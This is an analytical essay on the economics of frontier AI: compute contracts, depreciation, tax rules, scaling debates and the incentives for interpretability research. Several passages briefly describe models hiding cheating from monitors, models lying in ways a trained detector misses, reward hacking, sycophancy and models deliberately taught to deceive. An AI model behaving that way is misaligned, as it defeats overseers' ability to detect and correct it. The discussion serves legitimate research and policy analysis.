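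These promises depend on Anthropic's ability to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion. Its revenue may well grow enough to cover these contracts, since in the first half of 2026 it was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. But if that growth stopped now, Anthropic couldn't pay Amazon and Microsoft what it had promised.

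A data centre's owner can replace a customer that fails, because the same chips can run almost anyone's models. Some companies also sell the chips they design. Google used to offer its AI chips (TPUs) only through its own cloud. It now installs them in customers' data centres and supplies them through Oracle and Crux AI, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon plans to start selling its Trainium chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

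Because chips have a market value, a borrower can also offer them as collateral. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023 and arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion more in 2024. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and rent them out, although by then they may be worth much less.

Collateral matters mostly to smaller companies. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter without pledging collateral, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Lenders relied on the strength of the whole company rather than a claim on particular machines.

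Suppliers sometimes lend to their own customers on terms that reward building computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to give Anthropic up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion, and Anthropic gets each instalment when it reaches a capacity target. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in the company and has an option to invest $20 billion more. Even if all of this money came back to Amazon as cloud fees, it would cover about 44% of the $110 billion contract, so the contract is only partly circular.

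### Customers waiting for capacity

The cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion between July and September 2026, and all three grew faster than in the previous quarter. The table shows revenue and profit in billions of dollars.

| Cloud division | Revenue | Growth over a year | Growth in the previous quarter | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 37% | 17.8 |
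| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 42% | – |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 82% | 11.1 |

Google's 103% growth includes sales of complete TPU systems. Customers pay for these once, rather than every month as they do for rented computing power, so this part of the growth is less certain to continue. Haranas reports that rented cloud services still brought in the vast majority of the division's revenue.

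All three companies say they could sell more if they had more machines. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said Google was working to add capacity to keep up, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in July Andy Jassy expected Amazon's cloud to run short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) quotes him as saying in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost at once. At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips a year.

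Anthropic, which buys compute, describes the same shortage as executives who have an obvious reason to tell investors that demand is strong. Its prospectus says that customers have consistently wanted more than its available compute could provide. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A laboratory that buys too little this year can therefore lose sales next year, with no quick way to recover them.

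The weakest sign comes from Microsoft, where the value of new contracts signed by business customers fell 12% from a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker. Its contract backlog stayed at about $677 billion after growing quickly for a year. Microsoft also depends heavily on OpenAI. Their arrangements brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter, about 11% of its total sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. One bad quarter for contracts may mean little, and Microsoft expects Azure to grow by as much as 50% next quarter.

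Amazon's cloud division added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, up from $65 billion a year earlier, while its revenue grew by 35%. With the same useful lives as in the earlier estimate for all four companies, depreciation on the new assets is about $18.5 billion a year. The division's annual revenue is running about $52 billion higher than a year ago, which is enough to cover that depreciation unless electricity, staff and financing take up most of the increase. Revenue would cover it comfortably if it grew by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy forecasts, but the depreciation will continue even if growth slows sharply.

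### Tax rules

Under current American law, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable income in the year it starts using them. Congress restored this rule in July 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and made it permanent for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. Much of a data centre's electrical and cooling equipment can also qualify, but its walls and roof do not, and the company must normally deduct their cost over 39 years.

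The benefit comes from timing, because the company deducts the same total either way. Without the rule, it would spread the cost of a server over six tax years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, and assuming money is worth 8% less a year from now, deducting $100 at once rather than over six years saves the company about $2.60. That 2.6% discount is too small to explain why capital spending has nearly tripled in two years.

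The same act lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. From 2022 to 2024, they had to spread that cost over five years and could deduct only a tenth of it in the first. In 2022, a company could therefore deduct the full cost of a server in the year it bought it, but only 10% of a researcher's salary. This favoured hardware, although the difference was again mostly one of timing. The bias is now gone for research done in the United States, but companies must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.

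Research can receive better tax treatment than hardware, because some of it earns a separate tax credit. The credit covers wages and rented computers but not the purchase of servers. To qualify, research must be intended to lead to a new or improved product or process. A project to find out why a training method works might qualify, but a study of how models represent facts would be less likely to unless the company could connect it to something it sells.

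State tax breaks are often worth more to a data centre than the federal timing rule. In 2025 more than 30 states offered tax incentives for data centres, usually by exempting their equipment from sales tax. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves $6 on a $100 server, more than twice the federal benefit. But salaries are not subject to sales tax, so the exemption mainly removes a disadvantage that hardware would otherwise have.

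### The case that this spending is right

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperformed other methods by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress slowed and simpler methods with more computing power overtook those programs.

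Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers wanted programs to choose moves by understanding the game as strong players do, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied mainly on searching through a massive number of possible moves. Sutton tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision, in which search or learning from large amounts of data eventually beat rules that experts had written by hand.

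If he is right, a company should buy compute and use methods that can absorb it. It can also use the chips it trains models on to serve customers later. Installing $10 billion of servers a year too early loses the company about a sixth of their useful life, or $1.7 billion, plus a year's financing costs, while installing them a year too late may lose it customers to a rival for much longer. Pichai made this argument in 2024, saying that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. The argument holds as long as demand arrives within a year or two.

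Sutton's lesson supports the four companies' plans less directly than people often assume. He was advising researchers on which methods to choose, and he expected computing power to become steadily cheaper, so a researcher could follow his advice on a fixed budget by waiting for prices to fall. In 2026 the companies are multiplying their budgets while memory prices rise. Sutton also has doubts about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use enormous amounts of compute but also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, so systems that learn from their own experience might overtake them.

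The essay also bears on interpretability. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He means that nobody should try to build those contents into a machine by hand. Researchers can still study what a trained network has learned, but someone who shares his view would expect that work to be slow.

### Lower error and higher revenue

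A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but customers pay for other things. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which very probably used more training compute than any earlier GPT model. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, and within two months announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

GPT-5 followed in August and was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on the first stage of training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With newer methods, spending the same $2 million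 on post-training could match that performance after a $20 million first stage.

This was a setback for one way of using compute, but it did not reduce the need for chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total compute for GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. It also expected laboratories to increase post-training so quickly that training runs would start growing again in little more than a year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that recent improvements came increasingly from post-training, but that more compute in pre-training still helped.

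### Diminishing returns

Under any of these scaling laws, each further improvement costs more than the last. If ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible error, a hundred times removes 51% and a thousand times removes 66%. The third tenfold increase removes only 15 percentage points, half as much as the first, and costs a hundred times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues use this to argue that cheap models will catch up. They compare a leading company, which multiplies its training spending by 3.57 every year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and from algorithms that make compute 2.8 times as effective each year. With the DeepMind exponent, the gap in error between their models grows for a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years the leader is spending about $336 million on a run,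 and its advantage is less than half its peak.

The result depends a lot on the exponent. With Kaplan's, the gap keeps growing for about ten years. The model also assumes that both developers are training on the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain what happens when models learn from their own attempts or from artificial data, which is how laboratories now get many of their improvements. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models sold at a low, fixed price have been catching up with the best, but the gap between small models and the best may still be growing.

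Small differences in error can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose an AI system has to complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake. If it fails at 1% of steps, it finishes the task 37% of the time, and if it fails at 0.5% of steps, it finishes 61% of the time. A customer would probably pay much more for the lower error rate, although half a percentage point looks trivial on a graph.

If models converge, laboratories are at greater risk than cloud companies. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). A laboratory would then struggle to charge extra for a model similar to its competitors', while Amazon could rent chips to all the laboratories. So as long as people keep using more AI, evidence of diminishing returns in training is only a weak argument against the four large companies'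 hardware spending.

### How long chips stay useful

Chips lose value faster than most things that companies build. If hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a new chip after six years does 7.5 times as much for the same money. Without a shortage, the owner of the old chip could charge only about 13% of its original hourly rent, which might not cover the electricity.

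Companies disagree about how to allow for this. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. At almost the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. If the four companies' servers and networking equipment lasted three years instead of six, the yearly charge for their 2026 purchases would rise from $79 billion to about $158 billion.

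So far the shortage has kept old chips in use. In November 2025 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that customers had booked all of its Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. He also said that when a contract for a batch of H100s from 2022 ended, CoreWeave rented them to a new customer at 95% of the old price. CoreWeave has an incentive to present its chips as durable, but a new contract is better evidence of that than an accounting assumption. The shortage makes it hard to tell how well old chips will hold their value once supply catches up with demand.

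### Whether ideas now matter more

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the period when scale was enough has ended. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research, this time with big computers. He doubts that making today's systems a hundred times larger would transform them, because they still generalise much worse than people do. He said companies liked scaling so much because it gave them a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might produce nothing.

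Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, reaches a similar conclusion in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between compute and performance is unreliable and changing quickly, and points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or so earlier. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. Llama trained on more text, but by the formula 6 × N × D it used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

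Both of them now run companies that cannot outspend the largest laboratories, so they stand to gain if ideas matter more than scale, but their examples are real. Gundlach and colleagues' own assumptions also support the view that ideas matter more, with better algorithms bringing twice as much yearly improvement as better hardware.

Scaling did not appear to be ending in 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In September Anthropic said its new model Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it was more efficient. Customer spending grew even faster than the models improved. But the laboratories had both more chips and better methods during this time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

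Most new training methods also take a great deal of compute to discover and test. A laboratory that fully accepted Sutskever's argument would still buy chips, though it might use more of them for experiments and fewer for one enormous training run. The ideas that he and Hooker want are mainly better ways to build and train models, and a laboratory could find several of them without learning much more about how the resulting models work internally.

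## The incentives to fund research on model mechanisms

A company can control who uses the chips it buys, but it can lose control of a discovery about how neural networks learn when it publishes a paper or when a researcher takes a job elsewhere. The American economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, argued that firms spend too little on basic research in large part because they can lose control of what they discover.

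### Benefits that a firm cannot keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives three causes of underspending on research. Research is risky because nobody can reliably predict its results. Whoever pays for a discovery can keep only some of its benefits, a problem called low appropriability. Knowledge is also expensive to produce but almost free to reuse, so any price that rewards the discoverer will deter some people who could have used the knowledge.

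A firm can't easily get around this by selling what it knows. A buyer can't judge a finding without hearing it, and after hearing it has little reason to pay. Patents help with products but much less with general findings. Arrow imagines tests that show a metal can resist high heat. Manufacturers who use the metal this way could pay a royalty. But the tests might also prompt another inventor to try chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make that inventor pay for the hint.

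The problem is worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic published a way to use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a small language model's internal activity into thousands of patterns that people can often recognise. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, now uses sparse autoencoders too. Anthropic may recover some of the benefit through its investment in Goodfire, but other users of the method pay it nothing. Findings also spread when people change jobs. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind.

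Nelson expected companies with many different products to do more basic research than specialised ones, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result. Arrow similarly argued that a large company can withstand some failures if it spreads its risk over many small projects. Both arguments apply to Alphabet, where a $50 million interpretability budget would equal about 0.025% of this year's planned capital expenditure.

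Firms pay for a great deal of other research. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* puts private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion. This is partly because most corporate R&D is development, which ends in a product the firm can sell. A firm will also fund research with large spillovers (benefits to people who did not pay) as long as its own share of the benefits is worth more than the cost.

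### How far spending could fall short

A simple model shows why a firm spends less on research when it keeps less of the benefit. Suppose research spending of x gives society a benefit of S√x, where S measures how productive the research is, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the benefit. Society should keep spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar of benefit, which happens at x = S²/4. A firm that keeps a share s of the benefit stops at x = s²S²/4, which is s² times the optimal amount.

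If S is 20 and all amounts are in millions of dollars, the best level of spending is $100 million, which produces $200 million of benefits. A firm that keeps 20% of the benefits spends $4 million, or 4% of that level. This produces $40 million of benefits, of which the firm keeps $8 million. If it spent the full $100 million, it would keep $40 million of the benefits and lose $60 million.

The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumed curve. If spending x produces a benefit of S times x to the power a, a firm that keeps a share s of the benefit spends s^(1/(1−a)) of the optimum. The table shows the result for a firm that keeps 20%. The last column gives the optimal level of spending if the frontier laboratories together behaved like this firm and spent the $250 million a year estimated earlier for interpretability.

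| Exponent a | Extra benefit from doubling spending | Firm's spending as a share of the optimum | Implied optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 11.7% | $2.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4% | $6.3 billion |
| 0.75 | 68% | 0.16% | $156 billion |

If a firm must either fund a project in full or drop it, there may be no shortfall. If the project costs $10 million and yields $100 million, a firm that keeps 20% receives $20 million and goes ahead. If the project yields $40 million, the firm would receive only $8 million, so it drops the project even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

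Nobody has measured the curve for interpretability, or the share of its benefits that a laboratory keeps. Other fields have the same gap. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complains that economists define underinvestment poorly and seldom quantify it. The public-good argument is a good reason to expect too little spending, but without these measurements it can't show whether the right amount is twice the present one or twenty times.

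### Racing against rivals

Competition also discourages research on model mechanisms, because a laboratory that stops to study its model may fall behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that it avoids a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

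A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between them. When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can afford this much caution, up to a maximum of 1:

caution = lead in skill ÷ e

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.4, so the leader chooses a caution of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own caution to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its caution to 0.6, the second team could win with a caution of almost 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.36 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. If e were 1, the leader would have to lower its caution to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

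More teams make disaster more likely, partly because the two best teams then tend to be closer in skill. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another.

All the teams would be better off if they were all more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for the average payoff before anyone knows who will lead. With two teams and e at 0.4, this payoff is 0.8 times the average caution. Raising the average caution from 0.5 to 1 would double each team's expected payoff, but a team that became more careful on its own could lose the race.

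In this model of a race, research that only reveals faults counts as caution because it takes people, chips and time away from training. Research that improves the next AI system counts as skill, so a race makes it more attractive. Interpretability research can do either, and a laboratory under pressure will tend to favour the projects that improve its systems.

The cost is too small to explain much of the present gap. Doubling the estimated $250 million for interpretability would cost about 0.3% of what the five leading laboratories spend on research compute. Delay is a bigger disadvantage, because a laboratory that holds back a finished model for two months while its researchers explain an odd result gives its rivals two months to catch up.

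The model also leaves out customers, who can punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race over many rounds in which firms divide the market according to their speed. In each round, customers may discover that a firm has skipped precautions and refuse to buy from it. If skipping them makes a firm twice as fast as its rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. A 25% chance of exposure cancels this gain, ignoring the cost of the precautions. If interpretability helped outside auditors expose careless firms, a careful laboratory would have a commercial reason to support it.

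Some evidence suggests that people behave as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A company's board may behave differently from people playing a simplified game.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several newer models. In one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so breaking up the largest companies could worsen the shortage of slower research. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy is therefore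 harmful in this model but helpful in the 2013 one, probably because firms that interact repeatedly can reward each other's restraint only if they can see it.

Toby Ord doubts that companies would settle on very low levels of safety, according to the AI-generated abstract of his unpublished paper *AI races*. They all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research.

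### Why companies pay for it anyway

Arrow observed in 1962 that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research. Interpretability is probably an exception, because the central estimates of annual spending on it are $250 million inside the frontier laboratories and $100 million outside them. The laboratories must have reasons to pay for it that outweigh the spillovers to others.

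One reason to fund this research is to repair faulty models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Before the release, its expert testers had noticed that something felt "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better tools might have let OpenAI trace that vague impression to a specific change in the model. Goodfire employees told the podcast Latent Space that correcting such behaviour after the main training is their first big commercial opportunity. They also cite reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

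Customers may also pay for explanations. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discusses demand for safety compliance, explained decisions and the removal of political bias from foreign models, though he has an interest in describing a large market. Some of the legal demand is real, since American lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit. But a lender can meet that duty by using a simpler model, so such laws don't necessarily create demand for research on large neural networks.

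Recruitment and reputation are less direct benefits. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who thinks taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it. Basic research can also convince buyers, especially governments, that a firm is competent. In 2024, Anthropic got a good deal of attention for a version of Claude in which researchers had strengthened the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, causing the model to keep mentioning it.

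Secrecy allows a laboratory to keep more of the benefit of its research. If its researchers discover why large training runs become unstable, the company can fix its own runs and tell nobody. Arrow points out that basic research is likely to have commercial value only when a firm can keep others from using it, and that withholding it slows everyone else's research. If five laboratories each spend $10 million to make the same discovery, they waste $40 million.

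A laboratory can't use research it keeps secret to build its reputation or impress recruits. It therefore has a reason to publish interpretability research that shows it is careful and to hide findings that make training cheaper. This may be why interpretability teams are so much more visible to outsiders than the laboratories' work on the science of deep learning.

### Goodfire and the dispute over training

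Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training, an approach it calls "intentional design". Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which the writer does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts in the ordinary way learns both the maths and the pirate talk. Goodfire's tools split the change each text would make to the model into labelled parts, so an engineer or another AI model could keep the maths and discard the rest. Simply blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but the company says other methods work.

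If the plan succeeds, interpretability would become a way to build better models, and competition would increase spending on it. Researchers could also measure their progress by how often training produces the result they wanted.

It is less clear that Goodfire could make much money from the largest laboratories. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of research, but its author, who has a team at Google DeepMind, doubts the business case in the comments. The author argues that a laboratory would not pay much more for a method than it would cost to rediscover, which is no more than about $25 million. With only about five such customers, the total would be $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's valuation. The author works for one of the possible buyers, but the argument is a practical example of Arrow's problem. For the same reason, Goodfire might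 do better with the many companies that adapt open models, or with its scientific partners, such as the Mayo Clinic.

Critics object to the plan itself because they want to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models. Suppose a model lies 100 times a day and a detector catches 90 of the lies. The company then trains the model to avoid whatever the detector flags, and the number of flags falls to nine a day. The model may now lie only ten times a day, or it may lie as often as before in ways the detector usually misses. Someone with only this detector can't tell which has happened.

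The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast with Goodfire's founders, links this worry to an OpenAI experiment in which models learned to hide their cheating. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion, one participant notes that choosing among the parts of each change is different from penalising whatever a detector flags. Another replies that this helps only if the engineers understand every part, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't. A third is more hopeful and compares the idea to human compassion, which responds to what a person believes about a friend's suffering and usually lasts a lifetime.

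Goodfire has some evidence for its position. It trained a model to make fewer false statements by rewarding it according to a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could affect the probe's reading only through what it wrote. Goodfire reports that the probe still worked on the model after training. A false statement is a fairly simple target, though, and a model that deceives its trainers on purpose might be much harder to catch.

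As a more general solution, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training requires tools that use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can use slower tools that need more compute. The company admits that all such solutions are "currently hypothetical". It also acknowledges that many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store information, so training that makes one tool unreliable might do the same to others.

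The Google DeepMind researcher adds that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable test. The researcher is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, since these could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. The researcher thinks laboratories are unlikely to adopt such methods soon because their training systems are hard to change, but one commenter on the post thinks the change would take a few days.

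The case for doing the research is strong because experiments can settle much of the disagreement, but the case for using the results in frontier models soon is much weaker. A buyer can easily see that a model makes fewer false statements, but not that future audits of the model have become less reliable. Much of the harm from less reliable audits would also fall on people outside the company, so a laboratory competing with others has an incentive to adopt the method before anyone has tested it properly.

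### Interpretability as training for engineers

Some people in AI safety claim that laboratories fund interpretability mainly because it trains engineers who can later do commercial work. Interpretability researchers do learn to run and modify large models, and laboratories know how to judge this work when hiring.

The claim is a weak explanation of the budgets. At the earlier middle estimate of $2.5 million a year per person for pay and compute, an interpretability team would be a very expensive training scheme. A laboratory that wanted more product engineers could hire them directly or let new recruits learn on the product. The claim would be more convincing if many interpretability researchers moved to commercial teams after a year or two, but the laboratories do not publish figures on such moves.

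The same skills probably have more effect on who enters the field. A student who isn't sure of finding a permanent research job can choose interpretability knowing that the skills also lead to well-paid engineering work. This makes it easier for the field to attract people but harder to keep them, because commercial teams can offer them jobs.

### Academics, foundations and governments

Spillovers that deter a firm are much less of a problem for an academic, whose career depends on other people using the work. In 1959, Nelson preferred universities to companies for basic research partly because universities were more likely to make their findings public. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still holds most of his original views but thinks it misleading to explain universities only as a remedy for market failure, because they have their own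 traditions and purposes.

He also says he was wrong, when he was younger, to believe that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain it led Shockley to new theory in physics. Deep learning offers academics many puzzles of this kind.

The culture of AI research gives academics less reason to study model mechanisms. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that benchmark scores and large experiments drive progress in AI more than explanatory theory does. Reviewers can immediately check a student's improved benchmark score, but an explanation that took two years to develop may hold only for small networks. Academics also have far fewer chips than companies. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding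 Go the Furthest?*, told the US Congress that efforts to draw on academic experts would have limited effect until those experts had more computing power.

Foundations do not need to profit from research on model mechanisms, but they must weigh it against other uses of their money. A donor who expects very powerful AI within a few years has reason to prefer tests and safeguards that could be ready in time. Donors may also hesitate to fund work that the laboratories would do anyway. This concern applies more to projects close to a laboratory's own research than to theory or independent checks on its models.

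Governments have the broadest reason to fund research on model mechanisms because they can count benefits to all their citizens. Watney argues that companies naturally put commercial applications ahead of a general understanding of how models make decisions, and that this understanding would help no matter which AI risk someone worries about. But other countries can use published findings, so each government has some incentive to let another one pay for the research. In the 1980s, critics accused Japanese firms of using the world's published science while adding little to it.

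The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews several serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but finds that the evidence still favours the view that markets alone provide too little research. Governments also have biases. Arrow cites the economist Charles Hitch, who thought that officials avoided risky projects and centralised too many decisions. An official who funds twenty basic research projects and sees fifteen fail may have chosen well, but would struggle to explain that to a legislature.

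## What research on model mechanisms has returned

The clearest saving from research on model mechanisms comes from the science of deep learning. In 2022 a team from Microsoft and OpenAI chose the training settings for a model with 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on a far smaller one. The experiments cost 7% as much as training the large model once. Laboratories have also gained cheap monitors and new ways to audit their models from interpretability research, but nobody seems to have estimated the dollar value of these tools.

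### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, several thousand in a medium-sized model. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those combinations. It turns the list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. In one common version, training minimises this sum:

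rebuilding error + λ × number of non-zero entries

A larger λ makes the network use fewer entries at a time. Researchers call each entry in the long list a feature, and hope it responds to one recognisable thing, such as a question mark or the topic of religion.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported Anthropic's early results on a one-layer model. Tens of millions of dollars then went into the field, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview by the blogger Scott Alexander. The features found in larger models turned out to be vaguer. For example, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

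In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each of a model's internal numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They fit the probe's weights to 4,046 labelled prompts given to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

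The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that was not in the training examples. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters. The team expected the autoencoder to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

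The probe clearly outperformed the other detectors. The team scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. The probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

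The autoencoder also lost some of the information. When the team gave a linear probe the rebuilt numbers instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.04–0.05. At that lower score, the probe would put roughly one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in a thousand or fewer before.

Sparse autoencoders helped the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the mistake also improved the probe, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's usefulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could catch such mistakes about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that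 they repeatedly believed promising results, only to see the gains disappear once they tried hard to find a good alternative.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason for these failures. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a model's numbers fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

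Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after testing them itself. It turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models that researchers had deliberately taught to deceive. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and his colleagues, proposed starting from practical safety problems and judging each method against simpler ones.

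Linear probes already have such a use. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its research on probes had helped it deploy them in Gemini to detect misuse, after earlier designs had failed on very long prompts. Gemma 2 performs about 18 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and a probe that reads one of its layers adds only about 7,000. Having a second model of the same size read every conversation would roughly double the computation.

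A probe is still a modest result for research meant to explain how models work. It shows that a model's internal numbers contain information about harmful intent, but not how, or whether, the model uses that information.

### Audits and other uses

Anthropic has used interpretability mainly to look for bad behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. In an experiment it published in March 2025, one group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but searching the training data also worked well, so the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors full access than for any one tool.

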